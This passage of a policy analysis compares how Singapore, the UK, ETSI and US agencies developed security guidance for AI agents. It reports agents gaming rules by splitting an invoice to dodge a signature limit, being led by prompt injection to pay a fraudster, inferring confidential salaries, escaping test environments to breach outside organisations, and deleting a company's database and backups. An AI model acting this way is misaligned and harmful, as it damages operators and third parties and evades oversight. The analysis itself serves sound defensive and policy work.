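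On its page for the final version, CSA gives the dates of the consultation and thanks its industry, government and international partners. It doesn't give the number of submissions, summarise them or explain which suggestions it accepted. The page still describes the addendum as released "for public consultation", so a hurried reader could mistake the final version for the draft.

The Chamber and CrowdStrike published their comments, so outsiders can compare them with the final guidance. But two published responses are too few to show what respondents as a whole wanted. Both are favourable to the draft, and organisations probably prefer to publish comments that will not embarrass them or the agency. If a small Singaporean company had emailed CSA to say that the method was too complicated to use, the email might never have become public.

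### The UK's call for views

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) began its consultation in May 2024, before many companies were using agents. Its call for views included a draft code of practice with 12 principles. The draft drew heavily on guidelines that the National Cyber Security Centre had published with foreign partners six months earlier. DSIT proposed to publish the code and then use it as the basis for an international standard, and it asked respondents about both steps.

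The call stayed open until August and received just over 120 responses. DSIT published its reply and the final code on 31 January 2025. It reported that 80% of respondents supported the two-part plan and that support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

These percentages show opinion more clearly than anything on CSA's page, but they can't show whether respondents liked the wording. Few security specialists would oppose the principle that companies should secure their infrastructure. As with the US docket, the figures also cover only people who chose to respond.

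A comparison of the two versions of the code is more informative:

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Final code, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 12 principles, covering design, development, deployment and maintenance | 13 principles, with a new stage for the end of a system's life |
| Threats | Model the threats | Evaluate the threats and manage the risks |
| People | Let AI-specific risks inform decisions about how users interact with the system | Enable human responsibility for AI systems |
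| Communication | With end users | With end users and others the system affects |
| Those in charge of data | "Data controllers" | "Data custodians" |

The new thirteenth principle covers the disposal of data and models. If the company replaced its purchasing assistant, for example, it should delete the old one's stored notes, which could contain suppliers' bank details. A company could have followed the draft's 12 principles and still left those notes on a forgotten server.

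The change to the principle on communication also matters for agents. A supplier who doesn't use the purchasing assistant may still go unpaid if it makes a mistake, and the final code recognises such people as "affected entities". The new name for those in charge of data is a smaller but useful change, since "data controller" already has a different meaning in British data protection law.

DSIT attributed its revisions to the feedback and explained them by theme, so readers can connect a change to a concern that respondents raised, but usually not to a particular respondent. This is much better than having only the draft and final texts. However, DSIT still decides which concerns to mention, and a respondent whose objection is missing from the summary has little way of showing that others shared it.

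DSIT also published a guide to putting the code into practice. Like CSA's addendum, the guide gives examples for different kinds of organisation. With these examples in the guide, DSIT could keep the code short.

### From the code to a European standard

DSIT took the code and the guide to ETSI's technical committee on securing AI. ETSI has more than 900 member organisations, including companies, universities and government departments. Members can propose text, comment on drafts and take part in the committee's decisions. The committee normally works by consensus but can vote if it fails to agree.

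ETSI first published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. This step was quick because a committee can approve a specification without asking national standards bodies. The specification kept the code's 13 principles and divided them into 72 numbered provisions, which are much easier for an auditor to check than general principles.

ETSI then developed the specification into a full European standard, EN 304 223, and announced it in January 2026. A full standard has to go through the enquiry and vote by national standards bodies. BSI, the British Standards Institution, handles both for the UK, which kept its place in ETSI after leaving the European Union. Larger countries have more votes, and a standard needs at least 71% of the votes cast to pass.

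Respondents to the Singapore and DSIT consultations could not vote to block the text. At ETSI, the national standards bodies vote, so a small developer that disliked a provision would have to persuade BSI, which would then have to find allies in other countries.

### What the standard requires of an agent

None of the standard's 13 principles is specifically about agents, but its general requirements apply to them. Under the most relevant one, if an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, its developer and operator must give it only the permissions it needs to function and must assess the risk of those permissions. Limiting permissions in this way, known as least privilege, would prevent the purchasing assistant from accessing payroll.

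It would not necessarily stop the $18,400 payment to the fraudster, because paying suppliers is the assistant's job. A good risk assessment might reveal the problem, but the standard does not give the company steps for finding it. Singapore's method is better here, because a company that follows the invoice through the workflow will reach the point where the fraudster's account number enters the payment system.

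The standard's other provisions support human oversight and require operators to log what the system and its users do. Logs would help the company work out why the assistant paid the wrong account. The standard also includes indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software, although it was written for chatbots and fraud detectors as much as for systems that take actions.

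The standard's general wording makes it less likely to go out of date. AmChamSG praised CSA for covering two protocols that agents use to communicate, the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Network Protocol. But the Agent Communication Protocol's developers had already announced in August 2025, two months before CSA released its draft, that they would merge their work into a rival protocol. A standard that takes a year and a half to agree could not keep up with such changes, so it is sensible to leave these details to guidance that an agency can revise on its own.

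### The two routes compared

| | Singapore | UK and ETSI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Agents | AI systems in general |
| Who could comment | Anyone, by email | Anyone, on the UK draft; then ETSI's members; then anyone, through a national standards body |
| Who decided | CSA | DSIT on the code; ETSI's committee on the specification; national bodies on the standard |
| Time from the first draft | Just under 8 months to the final guidance | 8½ months to the code, 11 to the specification, 20 to the announcement of the standard |
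| Account of the comments | Dates and thanks on the page for the final version | Number of responses, levels of support and reasons by theme, for the code |

The first stage took about the same time in both countries. CSA published its final text five and a half months after comments closed, and DSIT published its own after just under six. DSIT also produced a written reply in that time, so the UK case gives little reason to think that explaining decisions must delay guidance by much. However, CSA's document is longer and more technical than the UK code, so the text itself may have needed more work.

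Europe took the extra year to reach agreement between organisations and then between countries. The agreement helps a company that sells its purchasing assistant in several countries, because one standard could replace a different set of questions from each customer. It does very little for a company worried about a new kind of attack, because the standard's principles date mostly from 2024, when the usual worry about an AI system was that it would produce bad output.

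Both routes were more open at some stages than at others. Singapore's was simplest at the public stage, when anyone could comment by email, but CSA had already developed the draft with chosen partners. The UK route offered more opportunities to comment, but each required more knowledge of the process than the last. A university researcher could have answered DSIT's questions in an afternoon, but following the text through ETSI would have meant working through a member organisation or a national committee and attending many meetings.

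Changes were easiest to trace in the middle of the UK route, where the draft, the final code and the government's reasons were all public. Once the text reached ETSI, members could follow the discussion much more easily than outsiders. Someone comparing the code with the standard can see that a provision changed, but may not be able to find out who proposed the change or why the committee accepted it.

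Standards committees often record comments in a table that lists the passage each comment refers to, the change the commenter wants and the committee's decision. Agencies such as CSA could publish a similar table without naming anyone who asked for confidentiality. The row for the Chamber's question about "adequate" oversight would show whether CSA had added an explanation, thought the existing text was clear enough, or left each company to decide what the word meant.

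## What US agencies published after the comments

CAISI asked its questions before it had drafted any guidance, so readers can't compare a draft with a final text, as they can for Singapore and the UK. US agencies published several documents relevant to AI agents after comments closed on 9 March 2026, but some of that work had begun long before. Each project's start date and the sources its authors credit are better evidence of whether the comments influenced it than its publication date.

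| Work | Date | What went into it |
|---|---|---|
| Control overlays for AI systems | Concept paper, August 2025; still in progress | Feedback by email and through an open Slack channel |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Launched February 2026 | Input from CAISI's request and the NCCoE's paper on agent identity |
| Report on monitoring AI systems after release | March 2026 | Three workshops in 2025 and a literature review |
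| Summary of the responses (AI 800-5) | May 2026 | The comments |
| Workshop on AI incidents | May 2026; report in November | A task from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 |
| Practices on incidents in training and evaluation | October 2026 | The May workshop, CAISI's own tests and feedback from a consortium group |
| Principles for agent identity | October 2026 | Comments on the NCCoE's paper |

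Only the summary is explicitly based on the docket, and it reports opinions without giving advice. The identity principles also drew on public comments, but from a separate consultation. The repeated calls for more guidance in the monitoring report came from the earlier workshops and literature, though they are easy to mistake for docket comments because NIST (2026) published the report in the month that comments closed.

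CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative while it was still collecting comments. According to ExecutiveGov, the initiative's three priorities are industry-led standards for agents, with American leadership in the international bodies that set them; open-source protocols; and research on agents' security and identity. NIST had chosen these priorities before the comment deadline, but it encouraged people to contribute by answering CAISI's request, so the comments could still affect what the initiative produces.

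### Why CAISI became CAISSI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in official communications. The order's stated reason is that the old term no longer captures what the technology can do. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which reprints the text, describes the change as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI.

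The order is the obvious reason for the centre's new name, though NIST's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, doesn't explain the change. The page lists much the same duties that the Commerce Department gave CAISI in June 2025, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests of their systems.

The new vocabulary can confuse readers because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, while an "SI agent" in a federal document may be an ordinary AI agent, such as the purchasing assistant. Agencies did not have to change older documents, so a search for "AI agent" will find CAISI's request but may miss later guidance on the same subject.

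### An overlay for agents

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls. Federal agencies must use it for their own systems, and many companies choose to. The catalogue covers every kind of system, so its wording is general and many controls leave blanks for an organisation to fill in. A control overlay fills in some of those blanks for one kind of system and explains how to apply the relevant controls.

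NIST (2025) released its concept paper for AI overlays on 14 August 2025. The agency proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, several agents working together, and AI developers.

NIST has not published a draft overlay for agents, so the middle column below only illustrates what one might contain. It adapts the catalogue's least-privilege control, AC-6, and an optional addition to that control on reviewing privileges.

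| What the catalogue requires | What an overlay for single agents might add | What the company would do |
|---|---|---|
| Give users, and software acting for them, only the access their tasks require | Limit the values an agent can pass to a tool, as well as which tools it can use | Let the purchasing assistant pay only accounts in the supplier records, which it can't edit |
| Review privileges at an interval the organisation chooses | Review them every 90 days, and whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change | Check the assistant's permissions before moving it to a new model |

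The limit on values would stop the $18,400 payment to the fraudster. A careful security officer might get the same result from the catalogue alone, but another could reasonably decide that an assistant used to pay suppliers needs permission to make payments, and add no further limit.

Many respondents to CAISI, including Microsoft, wanted this kind of guidance, according to the Technology Policy Institute. But NIST had proposed the overlays nearly five months before CAISI published its request, so the comments can't have started the project. Some respondents may have been supporting work they already knew about.

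The comments could still influence what the overlays contain and which ones NIST finishes first, but there is little sign so far that they have changed the order. On 8 January 2026, the day CAISI's request appeared in the Federal Register, NIST released an outline of an overlay for predictive AI, such as a system that scores payments for fraud risk. NIST called the outline a discussion draft and asked for initial feedback by 13 February, before it wrote a full draft for comment. On 20 October, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed both agent overlays as proposed, and the predictive AI outline was the only draft overlay on the page.

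Anyone interested can join the Slack channel and discuss the overlays with the NIST staff who lead the work. This suits a small company with one practical question and no time to write a formal comment. Staff can also ask commenters what they meant, which is difficult in a docket. But an idea from the chat may end up in the text with no formal comment for outsiders to compare it with. People who can follow a channel for a year are also more likely to work for a large company or a security vendor than for a firm with five employees.

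NIST wants the overlays to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. Even when finished, they might not cover failures such as the purchasing assistant splitting an invoice to avoid the signature rule, which reveals no secrets, corrupts no records and shuts nothing down.

### When an authorised agent causes the harm

Anthropic raised this problem in its filing to CAISI when discussing incidents. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident centres on events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". Anthropic argued that an agent can do harm without meeting either condition. In one of its examples, a company bars an agent from the personnel system, but the agent works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it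 is allowed to read.

Anthropic found the same assumption throughout NIST's guidance. The agency's main publication on incident response, SP 800-61, gives seven examples of incidents, and each begins with "an attacker". A 2024 draft on the risks of generative AI mentioned systems with wrongly specified goals, but NIST removed that wording from the final version.

Anthropic's argument is slightly overstated, because the statute also counts violations of security or acceptable use policies as incidents. The salary case would qualify if the company had a rule against inferring confidential information, and the split invoice might qualify if the signature rule counts as a security policy. But few companies will have written a rule for every method an agent might find, so the argument holds for cases nobody foresaw.

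On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published practices for incidents in AI training and evaluation. Their term "control incident" covers significant uninstructed actions that break an operator's explicit or implicit limits. The National Law Review notes that in a cybersecurity incident the AI system may be the target, while in a control incident it is the source. An event can be both kinds of incident, for example if an agent breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative.

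This definition largely meets Anthropic's objection because it doesn't depend on whether the agent had lawful authority or on what happened to any data, and the word "implicit" covers unwritten limits. Anthropic had asked for a shared vocabulary and doubted that any definition could settle every case in advance. Two companies could still disagree about whether a particular limit was implicit.

For the purchasing assistant, splitting the invoice would be a control incident. If a clerk spotted the two payments and cancelled them, the split would probably be a "near-miss", the agencies' term for an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but didn't become one. Paying the fraudster would be neither, because the agencies exclude actions caused by prompt injection.

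The exclusion is defensible because NIST treats prompt injection as a cybersecurity matter and plans to cover it elsewhere. But a company cannot classify an event until it knows the cause. On the day $18,400 goes to an unfamiliar account, the cause could be a hidden instruction or a badly scanned invoice. In either case, the company should stop the assistant and keep its records.

The distinction could also affect who pays for losses. Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, expects the new definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. An insurance policy limited to control incidents would not cover the payment to the fraudster.

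The agencies wrote the October document mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA was thinking particularly of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy agents, but they were not written for a company with a purchasing assistant.

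### Whether the comments changed the definition

Anthropic filed its comments in March, and in October the agencies published a definition that addresses much of its complaint. The comments came first, so they could have influenced the definition, but there are at least two other explanations.

NIST was already working on AI incidents. In July 2025 the AI Action Plan directed it to make AI part of incident response, and it held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026. In their slides from the workshop, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed one category for attacks on AI and another for harm from "misuse or malfunction". The second category included specification gaming, of which the split invoice is an example. They listed prompt injection under attacks, which is consistent with the agencies' decision in October to leave it out.

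The docket may still have had some influence. Cihon had worked on both CAISI's request and the summary of the responses, so he had probably read Anthropic's argument by May. But the slides cite the Action Plan as the reason for the work, and he may have reached the same view on his own.

The other explanation is that several companies reported agents escaping from test environments that summer. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation between July and October. The author's own count is above 80, but the article doesn't give the full list. In about half of the cases, the agents reached outside parties, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an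 Australian government health portal.

In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. An operator who makes that mistake lets an agent reach real victims even when no attacker is involved.

These events explain the October document's scope better than Anthropic's filing does. The agencies concentrated on training and evaluation, where the summer's incidents happened, while Anthropic's examples concerned deployed agents handling email, calendars and office files. In May, Raunak and Cihon proposed a broader category that included deliberate misuse and hallucinations, so the focus narrowed between the workshop and the publication.

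Most likely, the Action Plan got NIST working on AI incidents and the summer's events determined which ones it dealt with first. Anthropic's comments may have influenced the vocabulary. A published record of how the agencies chose the word "uninstructed", and who suggested it, would be much stronger evidence.

### Who had a say in the practices

The public could comment on the subject, but the agencies do not seem to have released a draft of the document for comment. NIST openly invited developers, incident responders, academics and others to the May workshop. Members of Task Group 8, part of NIST's AI consortium, later gave feedback on the practices. ExecutiveGov's account of how the agencies prepared the document mentions both steps but no public draft.

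The workshop also took place two months before the July incidents, so nobody could discuss them there. Speed is a fair defence, because a comment period as long as CAISI's would have delayed the practices until about the end of the year. But the agencies could have published them in October as an interim version and asked for comments afterwards.

MeriTalk reports that the advisory group is meant for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. These organisations know the most about how such agents behave, but some of them also ran the agents that caused the damage. The group would not normally include an organisation whose website an agent had broken into, or directly represent its interests.

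The Mitiga co-founder mainly criticises the agencies for neglecting these third parties. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belongs to the document's main audience. The co-founder also thinks the practices focus too little on the logins and tokens that a deployed agent uses to act. An organisation that an agent has broken into can't read the agent's internal records, which belong to the developer, but it can keep its own logs of what the agent did.

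Those logs matter because warnings can arrive months after a breach. According to the article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. An organisation that keeps logs for 90 days would have had six days left to save its evidence in the Australian case, and would already have lost the logs from the breach in the Google case.

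The practices advise developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. The criticism therefore goes too far if it means that the agencies forgot about victims, but the practices do not advise organisations on what to do when they receive such a notice. The author also has a commercial interest, because a security company gains customers when more organisations keep and search detailed logs. Even so, the delay between a breach and a warning is a good argument for keeping logs longer.

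Contracts would only partly solve the problem. The author recommends putting notification terms in contracts with agent vendors. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the May workshop also wanted stronger contract terms. But some of the summer's victims were not running the agents, so they may have had no contract with the developer responsible.

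### Requests still without an answer

The biggest gap is guidance for agents in everyday use. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. In May, an AI agent doing a routine task ran into mismatched credentials and deleted the company's main database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. This happened in ordinary business use, with no attacker involved. David Soto, head of security at the vendor Trellix, told IT Brew that government work on agents was "barely starting".

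NIST plans to fill some of this gap when it revises SP 800-61. MeriTalk reports that a Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and that a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. If NIST writes Part B for companies that use agents, that part could cover both PocketOS and the split invoice. The road map has no deadlines, and NIST says its plans will change with feedback.

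Other requests have received only partial responses:

| What respondents asked for | Nearest federal response |
|---|---|
| Overlays for single and multiple agents | Proposed in August 2025, but no draft |
| Standard tests of how well agents resist manipulation | CAISI's own tests, and a NIST programme launched in July that measures models' general performance on withheld data |
| Standards for agents' reliability | Malfunctions may come under Part B |
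| A shared database of AI vulnerabilities | A plan to study information sharing, and voluntary incident reports to CAISSI and the NSA |
| Mandatory incident reports | None from NIST, which can't impose them |

The test programme could become useful for agent security. It keeps its data from developers, so training a model to pass is harder than it is with published collections of attacks. But a company would learn little from a model's score on general tasks about whether a fraudster could fool its purchasing assistant. Anthropic asked for methods that would let a company test its own use of an agent, particularly in regulated industries, where companies can't accept a risk they have no agreed way to measure.

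Mandatory reporting depends on Congress. The Vanguard USA reports that senators are considering a bill that would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. The bill is much narrower than the Future of Life Institute's proposal. If it defines a security incident in the traditional way, suppliers might not have to report harm done by an agent that used only the access it had been given.
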